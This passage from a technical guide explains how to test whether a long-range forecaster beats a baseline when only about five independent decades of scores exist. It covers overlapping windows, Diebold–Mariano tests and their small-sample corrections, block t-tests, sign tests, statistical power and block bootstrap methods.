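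Shiller's ratio plays the part that the gap between two forecasters played above. Boudoukh and Richardson (1994), in *The Statistics of Long-Horizon Regressions Revisited*, gave formulas for how precise the different ways of running such a regression are. Suppose that returns are unpredictable and that the predictor has an autocorrelation of ρ from one month to the next, falling to ρ^j after j months. In a long record, the variance of the estimated slope from overlapping J-month returns, divided by its variance from disjoint ones, is

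1/J + (2/J²) Σ (J − j) ρ^j

where the sum runs over the lags from 1 to J − 1. If the predictor never changes, ρ is 1, the ratio is 1 and overlap brings no gain. If the predictor is independent each month, ρ is 0 and overlap brings the full gain, as if all the monthly windows were independent. Measures that compare share prices with earnings or dividends typically have a ρ of about 0.99. With fifty years of monthly data, the formula then gives the following figures.

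| Horizon | Disjoint windows | Independent windows that the overlapping ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 52 |
| 5 years | 10 | 12 |
| 10 years | 5 | 7 |

Going from five to seven independent periods at the ten-year horizon cuts the standard error by about a sixth, a much smaller improvement than a reader might expect from a chart with hundreds of points.

In *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020) simulated histories in which the predictor had no power to forecast returns, then ran the regression with overlapping and with disjoint windows. With 600 months of data, overlapping windows gave noticeably more precise estimates when the predictor's monthly autocorrelation was 0.7 or 0.9. When it was 0.99, the two methods were about equally precise.

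They also found that overlap can make the estimates more biased. The bias arises because the predictor reacts to the same shocks as the returns. For example, when share prices fall, the dividend yield rises in the same month. In a short record, this makes a useless predictor look useful on average, with either kind of window. In their formulas, the bias is up to 20% larger with overlapping windows than with disjoint ones, depending on the horizon and on how slowly the predictor changes.

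The formulas were tested with 100,000 simulated histories for each combination of settings. At a five-year horizon and a monthly autocorrelation of 0.95, the formulas give an extra bias of 20%. In the simulations, it was 19% with 100 years of data but 29% with 25 years, which contain only five non-overlapping windows.

A similar bias can arise when evaluating forecasters. Someone who raises their growth forecast after every boom is reacting to the same shocks that drive the outcomes. If an evaluator regresses later growth on these forecasts, the slope can be biased, and more so when the windows overlap. The average score difference is unbiased, with or without overlap, if the forecaster's true advantage is the same in every window, because each window then has the same expected score difference.

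Scoring the forecaster at several horizons does not make up for a short record, because agreement between horizons is weak confirmation when the estimates come from the same years. Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005) calculated in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* that when a predictor has no predictive power and changes as slowly as the dividend yield, its estimated slopes at the one-year and five-year horizons have a correlation of 94%. A predictor that looks good at one year by luck will therefore almost certainly look good at five.

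### When overlapping windows are worth using

When two forecasters' disagreement never changes, overlapping windows add nothing to the comparison if the record divides evenly into disjoint windows, as A's does. Most records don't divide evenly. If A's history were a year shorter, only four disjoint windows would fit, and nine of the 49 years would go unused. The 40 overlapping windows would use every year and give about as much information as 4.4 independent ones.

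The evaluator would also have to choose where the disjoint windows start. In a 49-year record the first could start in any year from 1 to 10, which gives ten different sets of four windows. A window might end just before a crash in one set and just after it in another, so A might beat the baseline in some sets and lose in others. Averaging over all the overlapping windows removes this choice, so the evaluator can't cherry-pick the most flattering set.

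It makes sense to score every window and report the effective sample size next to the average score. The evaluator should calculate it for each statistic, because the same 41 windows may be equivalent to 4.5 independent ones for comparing two forecasters that rarely change their forecasts, and 6.5 for estimating one forecaster's average squared error. Asking several questions about the same years may also add information if the answers depend on different shocks.

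### Dependence in the scores, not the outcomes

All these figures depend on the autocorrelation of the scores, which can differ greatly from that of the outcomes. Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, showed this with simulated forecasts of simple mathematical systems. In one system the outcomes were correlated over time but the scores were not, while in another the scores showed linear correlation but the outcomes did not. An evaluator who checked only the outcomes would have corrected for autocorrelation needlessly in the first system and failed to correct for it in the second.

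Jarman and Smith also propose a way to measure the dependence directly. In one example they used 128 scores for forecasts of the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions switch unpredictably between two regions. The correlation between successive outcomes was about 0.96, but between successive scores it was only 0.45. They split the scores into eight blocks of 16 and averaged each block, and the averages had a variance of 0.15. When they redrew the scores in random order to remove the dependence, the variance was 0.05, so a block of 16 successive scores was about as informative as five independent ones.

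This works poorly for a record like A's. The 41 windows make only four blocks of ten, and neighbouring blocks still share years, so any estimate of the variance of the block averages would be very unreliable. Jarman and Smith warn that resampling methods have difficulty with very small samples.

Estimating the autocorrelations from the 41 scores and putting them into the formula is no safer. The estimates use each score's deviation from the record's own average, and these deviations always add up to zero. The square of their sum, which equals the sum of their squares plus twice the sum of the products of all pairs, is therefore also zero, whatever the true dependence. If an evaluator includes every lag, the formula's denominator is zero and the effective sample size is infinite.

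Newey–West standard errors, a common correction for autocorrelation, avoid that absurd result by ignoring distant lags and giving the others less weight, but they still rely on estimates from the same few decades. For a record with about five separate periods, a better starting point is to assume an autocorrelation of 1 − j/h, where j is the lag and h is the length of the forecast window. An evaluator should assume less dependence only for a specific reason, such as evidence that the two forecasters often swapped sides.

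## Test one forecaster against another when periods are few

After adjustment for overlap, A's average advantage of 0.16 was 2.2 standard errors above zero. That would be significant at the usual 5% level in a large sample, where the cutoff is 1.96. But that cutoff is only right if the evaluator knows the standard error almost exactly, and about five separate decades are too few for that. The evaluator also had to assume how the scores were correlated over time. The Diebold–Mariano test, the most common way to compare two forecasters, estimates the correlation from the scores instead. Econometricians have proposed many corrections to the test for short records, and the corrected versions give conflicting results for A.

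### From score differences to a test statistic

Diebold and Mariano's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995) introduced the test, which uses only the forecasters' scores. It works with any scoring rule and applies equally to a statistical model, a survey, or a person who can't explain how they reach their forecasts.

The evaluator begins with the n score differences, one for each forecast window, and their average, d̄. The next step is to measure how the differences move together. The autocovariance at lag j is

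γ(j) = Σ (d(t) − d̄)(d(t + j) − d̄) / n

where the sum runs over every pair of score differences j steps apart. At lag 0 this is the ordinary variance. A positive value at lag 1 means that good windows tend to follow good windows. The evaluator then adds up the autocovariances to get the long-run variance, which governs the average of a dependent series:

long-run variance = γ(0) + 2 × [γ(1) + γ(2) + γ(3) + …]

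Dividing it by n gives the variance of the average, so the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(long-run variance / n)

If the scores are independent, every autocovariance after lag 0 is zero and DM is the ordinary t-statistic. A's 41 windows have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, falling to 0.1 for windows nine years apart, so the true long-run variance is 9.2 times the ordinary variance. The effective sample size is therefore 41/9.2, or about 4.5.

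When two forecasters are equally good and the record is long, DM follows a standard normal distribution, so an evaluator declares a difference in skill if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The normal distribution depends on two assumptions, stationarity and weak dependence. Stationarity means that the score differences have the same average and variance throughout the record, and that the correlation between any two of them depends only on how far apart they are. A forecaster who improves with experience violates this assumption. Weak dependence means that the correlation fades quickly compared with the length of the record, which is doubtful when a baseline errs in the same direction for thirty years.

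### Why the original variance estimate fails

An evaluator has to stop adding autocovariances somewhere, because the sum of all the estimated ones is always zero. Diebold and Mariano stopped at lag h − 1, where h is the horizon in steps. If a forecaster uses the available information as well as possible, two errors can be correlated only if their windows share surprises, and windows that start h or more steps apart share none. For A's ten-year forecasts, this means adding nine autocovariances.

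With 41 windows, the estimate of the long-run variance is usually much too small, averaging only 57% of the true value if A's scores have the correlations above. The evaluator measures each score against the record's own average, so luck that favoured A equally in all fifty years would raise that average without changing the deviations from it. The shortfall shrinks as the record gets longer relative to the horizon, but it is large here because A's horizon is about a quarter of the number of windows.

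The estimate of the long-run variance can even be negative, which a real variance never is. Suppose four forecasts at a three-step horizon have score differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3. The average is 2, so the deviations are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The ordinary variance is 1, and the autocovariances are −0.25 at lag 1 and −0.5 at lag 2. The estimated long-run variance is therefore 1 + 2 × (−0.25 − 0.5) = −0.5, and the DM statistic can't be computed because it requires the square root of a negative number.

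Diebold and Mariano thought negative estimates of the long-run variance would be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that they are common when records are short and horizons long. They simulated 10,000 pairs of equally accurate forecasters for each combination of record length and horizon. At a horizon of six steps, with no serial correlation in the forecast errors, the estimate was negative in 42% of the records with eight scores and 22% of those with 16. Strong serial correlation lowered these figures to 37% and 12%. In simulations matched to a published study of euro-area inflation, about a third of the estimates were negative for 21 forecasts made 12 quarters ahead.

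A's ratio of scores to steps is close to that of 16 scores at a horizon of four, where 5% to 12% of the estimates were negative, depending on the serial correlation. An evaluator of such a record therefore has a small chance of getting a negative estimate and being unable to compute the statistic.

Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test always declares a difference in skill. Harvey and colleagues found that this pushed the false-alarm rate as high as 47% in a test designed to have a 10% rate. They found that treating a negative estimate as a failure to find a difference worked better, although the false-alarm rate still reached about 16% in some cases and the test had less power.

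### The small-sample factor and Newey–West

The best-known repair comes from Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*. It multiplies DM by

√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

For 41 windows at horizon 10, the expression inside the square root is (41 + 1 − 20 + 2.2)/41, or 0.59, so the factor is 0.77. This offsets almost all of the average shortfall, since 57% divided by 0.59 is 97%.

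The factor corrects the variance estimate on average, but the estimate is still noisy, and a record whose variance came out low by chance would still produce a large statistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold partly allowed for this by replacing the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which has a higher cutoff when there are few observations. But they used n − 1 degrees of freedom, which for A is 40 and gives a cutoff of 2.02. Degrees of freedom measure how much independent information a variance estimate rests on, and five separate decades contain far fewer than 40 independent pieces.

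Newey–West estimates avoid negative variances by giving less weight to more distant lags. The estimate is

γ(0) + 2 × Σ (1 − j/M) γ(j)

where the sum runs over the lags below M, the bandwidth. The choice of M matters a great deal. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a paper about a free software package that runs many of these tests, give a common default of 4 × (n/100)^(2/9), rounded up. For 41 windows this is 4, so the estimate uses only the first three lags, with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Windows that start three years apart share seven of their ten years, yet the estimate treats anything beyond that distance as independent.

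For A's record, the default captures on average only 27% of the true long-run variance, which nearly doubles the test statistic. The statistic is similarly inflated in simulated stock-market histories. With fifty years of monthly data, a five-year horizon and a useless predictor that moved as slowly as Shiller's ratio, the average Newey–West standard error was only 55% of the correct one. A test meant to give false positives in one direction 2.5% of the time gave them 12.1% of the time.

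Raising the bandwidth M includes more lags but makes the estimate noisier, because longer lags have fewer pairs of scores. Raising M while keeping the cutoff of 1.96 can therefore increase the false-alarm rate.

### Cutoffs that allow for a noisy variance

Newer methods raise the cutoff to account for noise in the variance estimate. Econometricians call them fixed-smoothing tests because their theory assumes that the amount of smoothing does not grow with the length of the record.

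One version keeps the Newey–West weights but uses a larger bandwidth, 1.3 × √n rounded up, which is 9 for A. The cutoff depends on b, the bandwidth as a share of the record. Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang worked out an approximation for the two-sided 5% level, which Shin and Schor reproduce:

cutoff = 1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

For A, b is 9/41, or 0.22, so the cutoff is 2.63. As b shrinks towards zero, the cutoff returns to 1.96.

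Another version measures slow swings in the scores directly, since those are what make the average uncertain. The evaluator lays a set of cosine waves across the record. The first falls from a peak at the start to a trough at the end, so it picks up any difference between the early and late scores. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle. Each wave gives one reading,

λ(j) = √(2/n) × Σ d(t) cos[πj(t − ½)/n]

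and the average of the squared readings estimates the long-run variance. The usual number of waves is 0.4 × n^(2/3), rounded down. For A this is 4, so the statistic has a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and a cutoff of 2.78. A related estimator, which Harvey and colleagues recommended in 2017, uses two or three complete waves for a record of this length. Its cutoff is 2.78 with two and 2.45 with three.

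The table compares these methods for A. The calculations again use an average of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.139 for the 41 score differences, and they set the estimated autocovariances to their average values under the correlations described above. Results from a real record would vary around these figures.

| Method | Average share of the true long-run variance | A's statistic | 5% cutoff |
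|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nine lags | 57% | 2.9 | 1.96 |
| Original with the 0.77 factor | 97% | 2.2 | 2.02 |
| Newey–West, bandwidth 4 | 27% | 4.2 | 1.96 |
| Newey–West weights, bandwidth 9, raised cutoff | 44% | 3.3 | 2.63 |
| Four cosine waves | 66% | 2.7 | 2.78 |

A would count as skilled under four of the five methods, but all five use the same data. The raised cutoff of 2.63 does not make up for an estimate that captures less than half of the variance. The cosine method comes closest to a fair test, but with this much overlap its false-alarm rate is still roughly 9% instead of 5%. These methods were designed for records in which the correlation dies out over a small part of the history, but A's correlation takes ten of the fifty years to die out.

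### A t-test on the five decades

Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed a simpler approach that avoids estimating autocovariances. The evaluator splits the record into q blocks, averages the scores in each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the q averages. If m̄ is the mean of the block averages and s their standard deviation, then

t = m̄ / √(s²/q)

with q − 1 degrees of freedom.

The blocks need to be independent. If the evaluator cuts 40 of A's overlapping windows into five blocks of eight, neighbouring blocks still share years. The correlation between their averages is about 0.35, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to roughly 11%. If the evaluator instead takes one disjoint window per decade, the windows share no years, and the test becomes a t-test on the five numbers in A's original table.

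The mean of those five numbers, 0.16, has a standard error of 0.062, so the t-statistic is 2.58. The cutoff for 4 degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that A and the baseline are equally good (p = 0.06).

This is a near miss, and small changes would reverse it. If A had beaten the baseline by 0.05 in the fourth decade instead of trailing it by 0.05, the t-statistic would be 3.9. An evaluator who committed in advance to testing only whether A is better than the baseline could use the one-sided cutoff of 2.13, which A's t-statistic exceeds. Switching to that cutoff after seeing the scores doubles the false-alarm rate.

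The main advantage of the five-number test is that its false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, even in small samples, if the decades are independent and the score differences are normally distributed. An evaluator of a record like A's should report this test first and treat the more elaborate ones as supplementary.

### False alarms in simulated records

Shin and Schor tested the methods on simulated records of two forecasters that were equally accurate on average, so any difference a test found was a false alarm. One forecaster always predicted zero, and the other predicted the average of recent outcomes. Each combination of settings had 5,000 records. The table shows the false-alarm rates for 75 forecasts at a horizon of 12 steps, enough for about six disjoint windows.

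| Method | False-alarm rate (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.0% |
| Original with the small-sample factor | 10.8% |
| Newey–West, default bandwidth | 12.7% |
| Newey–West, larger bandwidth, cutoff still 1.96 | 11.8% |
| Newey–West weights, larger bandwidth, raised cutoff | 5.2% |
| Cosine waves | 4.5% |
| Five block averages | 4.5% |

The methods in the fourth and fifth rows compute the same statistic, so the fall in the false-alarm rate from 11.8% to 5.2% comes entirely from the higher cutoff. With 1,000 forecasts, all the methods had false-alarm rates between 3.6% and 5.7% at this horizon. The problem comes from short records, but few long-range forecasters will ever have records long enough to avoid it.

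The rates near 5% are probably too optimistic for a forecaster like A. In the simulation, each past shock affected the outcome half as much as the one after it, so its influence faded within a few steps. But in a ten-year total, a shock from nine years ago counts as much as one from last year. The simulated score differences also had some longer-lasting correlation from averaging recent outcomes, but it differs from the correlation created by ten years of nearly full overlap.

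Shin and Schor then gave the forecasters different accuracy and measured how often each method detected the difference, after adjusting the cutoffs so that every method had a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. With 75 forecasts at a horizon of 12, the power of the methods ranged from 5.4% to 7.6%, only slightly better than declaring a difference at random 5% of the time. With 1,000 forecasts, most of the methods detected the difference about 60% of the time. The test on five block averages detected it only 34% of the time, because it reduces a long record to five numbers. That loss of power is small for A, whose record holds only about five independent periods.

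The choice of method also matters for real forecasts. Shin and Schor compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of American economists, with a "no change" baseline for growth in the current quarter, using the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The economists were significantly better according to the original test, the small-sample factor and Newey–West, but not according to the fixed-smoothing tests or the test on five block averages. The Newey–West statistic was 2.24 with the small bandwidth and 2.26 with the large one, but the critical value was 1.96 for the first and about 2.64 for the second. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing results when the methods disagree.

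### Baselines that stay wrong for decades

These tests all assume that the correlation between score differences fades well within the length of the record. Comparing a forecaster with a simple baseline can break this assumption, even if the forecaster is excellent. A baseline such as "growth will be 2%" may be too high for fifteen years and then too low for twenty, which produces similarly long runs in the score differences.

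Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, measured how much strong dependence distorts the test, using a simulation in which the outcome depends on a slowly changing predictor. One forecaster follows the predictor but is always off by a constant amount, and the other ignores it and forecasts the long-run average. The test used 50 observations and already included the repairs for short records (Newey–West weights and the raised cutoffs). The table shows how often it declared a difference when the forecasters were equally accurate, and when one had an average squared error that was lower by 1.

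| Correlation of the predictor from one step to the next | Equally accurate | One more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 71% | 71% |

As the correlation rises, the test first loses power, and by 0.8 it detects a real difference less often than it raises a false alarm. As the correlation approaches 1, the test nearly always finds a difference, whether or not one exists, so the result is uninformative. The same correlation does less harm in a longer record. At a correlation of 0.9, the false-alarm rate was 18% with 100 observations, compared with 23% in the shorter record.

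Coroneo and Iacone also examined forecasts of euro-area inflation for the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. They compared a simple model that predicted inflation from its current rate with a constant forecast of 2%, the European Central Bank's target. One quarter ahead, the model had an average squared error of 0.135, against 1.418 for the constant. Even so, the model's advantage was not significant at the 5% level in the versions of the test least prone to false alarms. Inflation had stayed below 2% for most of the period, so the constant forecast was too high for years at a time.

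As a result, a good forecaster may find it harder to win convincingly over a bad baseline than over a fairly good one. This is a problem for long-range forecasting because the natural baselines, such as "no change" or a fixed base rate, tend to be wrong for long stretches. An evaluator can reduce the problem by adding a second baseline that updates, such as an extrapolation of the recent trend, as long as somebody could have applied it at the forecast origin. The results should include both comparisons, because choosing the baseline that gives the clearer answer would also produce false alarms.

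Even the t-test on five decades can be unreliable here, because it assumes that separate decades are independent. A baseline that is wrong for thirty years in a row makes three of the five numbers similar. If neighbouring decades have a correlation of 0.35, the false-alarm rate is roughly 11%, the same as for blocks that shared years. The evaluator can hardly detect such a correlation from five numbers, so they have to judge from the history whether the baseline's errors were likely to persist.

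### Six wins out of six

Diebold and Mariano also suggested the sign test, which counts how many windows each forecaster won and ignores the size of each score difference. One enormous error therefore can't dominate the result, and the test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution of score differences. If A and the baseline are equally likely to win each window, the number of wins follows the same odds as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses.

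A record of five independent windows cannot pass a two-sided sign test at the 5% level. The chance that a fair coin lands all heads or all tails in five tosses is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. With six tosses the chance is 3.1%, so the smallest record that can pass is six wins out of six. For ten-year forecasts, that means sixty years without a loss. A forecaster skilled enough to beat the baseline in 80% of decades would win all six only 26% of the time. Forecaster A won four of five decades, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.375.

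Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, points out that the sign test is exact only for independent observations. Applying it to wins over the 41 overlapping windows would therefore repeat the naive mistake of treating them as independent, when two or three events could make A win 33 of the 41.

The sign test also ignores the sizes of the score differences, which are most of what a good scoring rule measures. A forecaster who wins four windows narrowly and loses the fifth badly gets the same result as one who wins four by a wide margin and loses the fifth narrowly. For five windows, the t-test is better unless the evaluator has a strong reason to distrust the sizes of the differences.

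### How long a record would have to be

The power of a t-test depends on the forecaster's edge relative to how much the score difference varies from decade to decade. For A, an edge of half a standard deviation would be an average score difference of 0.07, or about 7% more probability on the actual outcome than the baseline gave. Detecting an edge this large 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% test takes about 34 disjoint ten-year windows, or 340 years of forecasts. A one-sided test takes about 27 windows, or 270 years.

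With five decades, the same test detects an edge of half a standard deviation only 14% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a forecaster would need a true edge of about 1.7 standard deviations, enough to beat the baseline in more than 95% of decades. If A's true edge is exactly what the record shows, 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.139, it is 1.15 standard deviations. That is very large by the usual standards, but A would still pass only half the time with five decades, and would need eight or nine to pass 80% of the time.

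Ashley reached a similar conclusion for forecasters in general. He simulated pairs of forecasters to find how much smaller one's average squared error had to be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With ten observations and no correlation of any kind, one's error had to be less than a third of the other's. He concluded that ten or twenty observations are almost always too few, and that detecting a 20% reduction in squared error typically takes more than 100. If each observation covered a separate decade, collecting that many would take over a thousand years.

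In Ashley's results, a reduction of about 40% was also enough with ten observations when the same surprises affected both forecasters, giving their errors a correlation of 0.9. Shared surprises cancel when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, so the difference is less noisy. Two forecasters are therefore easier to compare if they answered identical questions in the same years than if they answered merely similar ones, even with the same number of windows.

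### Why a failure to reject is weak evidence

Skilled forecasters with short records often fail the test, so we can't conclude from A's 2.58 that A has no skill.

By design, 95% of forecasters with no edge fail the two-sided test. With only five decades of forecasts, 86% of those with a moderate edge of half a standard deviation also fail. A forecaster with no edge is therefore only 1.1 times as likely to fail as one with a moderate edge, so a failure should hardly change anyone's opinion. With 34 decades, only 20% of the moderately skilled forecasters would fail, and a failure would be much stronger evidence that a forecaster has no edge.

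A confidence interval shows this by giving the range of true advantages that the test would not reject. For A it is 0.16 plus or minus 2.78 × 0.062, or from about −0.01 to 0.33. The interval contains zero, so the test did not reject zero advantage. It also contains 0.33, twice the advantage that A showed. With an advantage that large, A would have given the outcomes about 1.4 times as much probability as the baseline did. An evaluator who wants to claim that a forecaster has no useful skill needs an interval narrow enough to exclude every useful advantage, and five decades rarely provide one.

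## Resample the record with a block bootstrap

The t-test on A's five decades is exact only if the score differences are normally distributed. A bootstrap does not need that assumption. It treats the data as if they were the whole population, as Horowitz explains in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018). The evaluator draws new samples from the record at random, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies from one sample to the next.

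Drawing A's 41 scores one at a time would destroy the correlation between neighbouring windows and give a standard error of 0.021, about the same as in the naive calculation. A block bootstrap keeps some of that correlation by drawing whole stretches of the record. For a record as short as A's, the interval it gives is still too narrow.

### Three ways to cut the blocks

The simplest version uses fixed blocks, which the statistician Edward Carlstein proposed in 1986. For n score differences and a block length of l, the evaluator follows these steps:

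1. Cut the series into consecutive blocks of l scores that do not overlap.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they hold n scores, and discard any excess.
3. Join the blocks in the order drawn and compute the average of the new series.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The standard deviation of these averages is the bootstrap standard error, and the middle 95% of them form the percentile interval.

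*The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations* (Kunsch, 1989) uses overlapping blocks. A moving block can start at any score with at least l − 1 scores after it, so there are n − l + 1 blocks to draw from. With A's 41 windows and a block length of ten, this gives 32 blocks, compared with four without overlap.

Politis and Romano introduced random block lengths in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994). The evaluator wraps the record around a circle, so that the first score follows the last, and picks a random starting point. After each score, the evaluator has a 1 in b chance of jumping to a new random starting point and otherwise takes the next score in the record, so blocks have an average length of b. Because a join can fall anywhere, the resampled series has the same statistical behaviour at every position, unlike a series built from fixed-length blocks.

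Lahiri (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of block bootstrap methods*, found that in long records these methods all have the same bias to a first approximation. He preferred overlapping blocks to non-overlapping ones, and found that random block lengths usually increase the error. Nordman (2009), in *A note on the stationary bootstrap's variance*, corrected part of this comparison by showing that blocks of random length are as precise as fixed-length blocks that don't overlap. Patton, Politis and White (2009), in *Correction to “Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap”*, found that overlapping blocks have a mean squared error about 24% lower than blocks of random length when each method uses its best block length. For a record like A's, the shared bias matters much more than the 24% difference.

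### Blocks have to be both long and numerous

A block preserves correlation only between the scores inside it. Suppose the evaluator cuts A's 41 windows into blocks of five. In the original record, the last window in a block shares nine years with the next window, but in the resampled record the next window may come from thirty years later. A's windows stay correlated until their origins are ten years apart, so the blocks should be much longer than ten windows.

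But the bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the variation between blocks, so it also needs many of them. A single block of 41 windows would preserve all the correlation, but every resample would be identical to the record, and the estimated uncertainty would be zero. Kunsch's proof that the method works therefore requires the block length to grow without limit as the record gets longer, while shrinking as a share of the record.

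A's record is far too short to meet both conditions. The table shows what fraction of the true variance of A's mean score the moving-block formula captures on average, if the scores have a correlation of 1 − j/10 at lag j.

| Block length | Separate blocks that fit in 41 windows | Average share of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 8% |
| 6 | 6 | 37% |
| 9 | 4 | 45% |
| 11 | 3 | 46% |
| 20 | 2 | 36% |
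| 41 | 1 | 0% |

No block length captures more than 46% of the true variance. Short blocks lose correlation at the joins, and long blocks leave too little variation between blocks. Even if the estimate were exactly 46% every time, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 18%. The estimate is also very noisy, which raises the rate further. A block length of nine captures almost the same share as Newey–West weights with a bandwidth of nine, because the two formulas are nearly equivalent.

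The problem would disappear only in a very long record. With blocks of 30 windows, the bootstrap would lose about 11% of the variance at the joins between blocks, and 30 such blocks would require about 900 years of forecasts.

### Rules for choosing the block length

Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, derived a rule that balances the two problems. For a block length of b and a record of N scores, the variance estimate has an approximate bias of −G/b and an approximate variance of bD/N. G is the sum of the autocovariances at all positive and negative lags, each multiplied by the size of its lag. D is 4/3 times the square of the long-run variance. The mean squared error is smallest when

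b = (2G²N/D)^(1/3)

If we set the ordinary variance of A's scores to 1, the long-run variance is 10 in a long record, G is 33 and D is 133. The formula gives b = 8.7, which rounds to nine windows. For random block lengths, Patton and colleagues corrected D to twice the square of the long-run variance, which gives an average length of about eight windows.

Nine is the best block length under this formula, but the estimate is still poor. Its bias is −33/9, or 37% of the long-run variance, and its standard deviation is 54% of that variance. The formula also assumes that blocks are short compared with the square root of the record length. For a record length of 41, the square root is 6.4, so the formula is not a good guide for a block of nine.

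This calculation uses the correlations we assumed for A. An evaluator who estimated them from the scores would do worse. Patton and colleagues simulated series of 200 observations, five times as long as A's record. When neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.7, the best length for overlapping blocks was 13. The estimated lengths had a standard deviation of about a third of that, and the resulting variance estimates averaged 74% of the true value. When the correlation was only 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimated lengths was 91% of the best length.

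Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, recommend a block length of around three times the fourth root of N, with the root rounded down. This gives six for A's 41 windows, which captures only 37% of the variance in the table. They chose the rule from simulations in which neighbouring scores had a correlation of at most 0.6, compared with 0.9 for A. They also sensibly advise trying several block lengths to see whether the result changes, but every length understates the uncertainty for A, so a stable result would not be reassuring.

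### Five decades give 126 resamples

The evaluator can avoid the joins by using the five disjoint windows as five ten-year blocks. Their score differences are 0.30, 0.10, 0.25, −0.05 and 0.20. Each resample is five draws from these numbers, with replacement. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of draws, but the order doesn't affect the average, so only 126 distinct combinations remain. Drawing 10,000 resamples therefore just repeats these 126, and drawing more adds no information about A.

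Most resamples differ quite a bit from the record. Only 120 of the 3,125 possible sequences, about 4%, contain each of the five decades exactly once, and about a third of all the sequences leave out any given decade.

The averages of the resamples have a standard deviation of 0.055, compared with the ordinary standard error of 0.062. The bootstrap value is smaller because resampling treats the five decades as the whole population, and so in effect divides the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four. Adding and subtracting 1.96 bootstrap standard errors gives a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.27. The percentile interval, calculated from all 3,125 sequences, is 0.04 to 0.26. Both exclude zero, but the t interval, −0.01 to 0.33, includes it.

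The bootstrap seems to show that A is skilled. Only 11 of the 3,125 sequences have an average of zero or less, and all of them include A's bad fourth decade at least four times. An evaluator might read this as a 0.35% chance of seeing such a record by luck, but the one-sided p-value from the t-test is 3%, nearly nine times as high.

The t interval is more trustworthy than the bootstrap interval. If the decades are independent and their score differences are normally distributed, the nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true average only 85% of the time. This is because it extends 1.96 × √(4/5), or 1.75, ordinary standard errors on each side, and a t-statistic with 4 degrees of freedom lies within 1.75 of zero 85% of the time. The corresponding test has a false-alarm rate of 15%. With ten blocks the coverage would be about 90%, and with thirty about 94%.

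A percentile interval also cannot extend beyond A's worst and best decades, −0.05 and 0.30, because the average of every resample lies between them. The t interval reaches 0.33, which is outside that range.

### What simulations and real forecasts show

Pohle and colleagues measured the same shortfall in much longer records. They simulated 1,000 records for each combination of settings and built 90% intervals for a forecaster's improvement over a benchmark. With 100 scores and a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring scores, the block bootstrap intervals contained the true improvement 78% to 82% of the time. Intervals that ignored the correlation contained it only 57% to 60% of the time. With 400 scores, the block bootstrap's coverage rose to about 86%.

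A hundred scores with that correlation carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, which is more than five times as much as A's record carries. The same method would probably have much worse coverage on A's record.

Intervals that account for correlation can also be wide. Pohle and colleagues used 116 quarters of data to compare two statistical models that forecast American growth, inflation and interest rates up to two years ahead. The model whose parameters changed over time had an average squared error 1.8% lower than the model with constant parameters, but the 90% interval ran from 14.4% higher to 18% lower. Accounting for correlation roughly doubled the width of some of their intervals.

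Very persistent dependence causes worse errors, and a longer record may not fix them. In *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) tested whether the share of outcomes inside conformal prediction intervals, whose widths are set using past errors, differed significantly from the intended 90%. Some of their simulated series had long memory, meaning that correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. The table shows how often tests with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate raised a false alarm under the strongest memory in the paper's tables.

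| Method | 4,096 observations | About a million observations |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-block bootstrap | 32% | 44% |
| Newey–West-type variance estimate | 28% | 44% |
| Block sampling | 14% | 6% |

Block sampling takes many shorter stretches of the past, sets an interval on each one, and checks it on the next. It uses the errors from these trials as the reference distribution, without assuming that they are normal. A million observations contain plenty of such stretches, but A's fifty-year record does not contain even one shorter stretch that could stand in for the whole.

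In a fifty-year record, a baseline that is wrong for thirty years at a time can look much like long memory. With a million observations, all three methods had false-alarm rates below 6% under the weakest memory tabulated, but the moving-block bootstrap and the Newey–West-type estimate still had rates of about 13% under intermediate memory.

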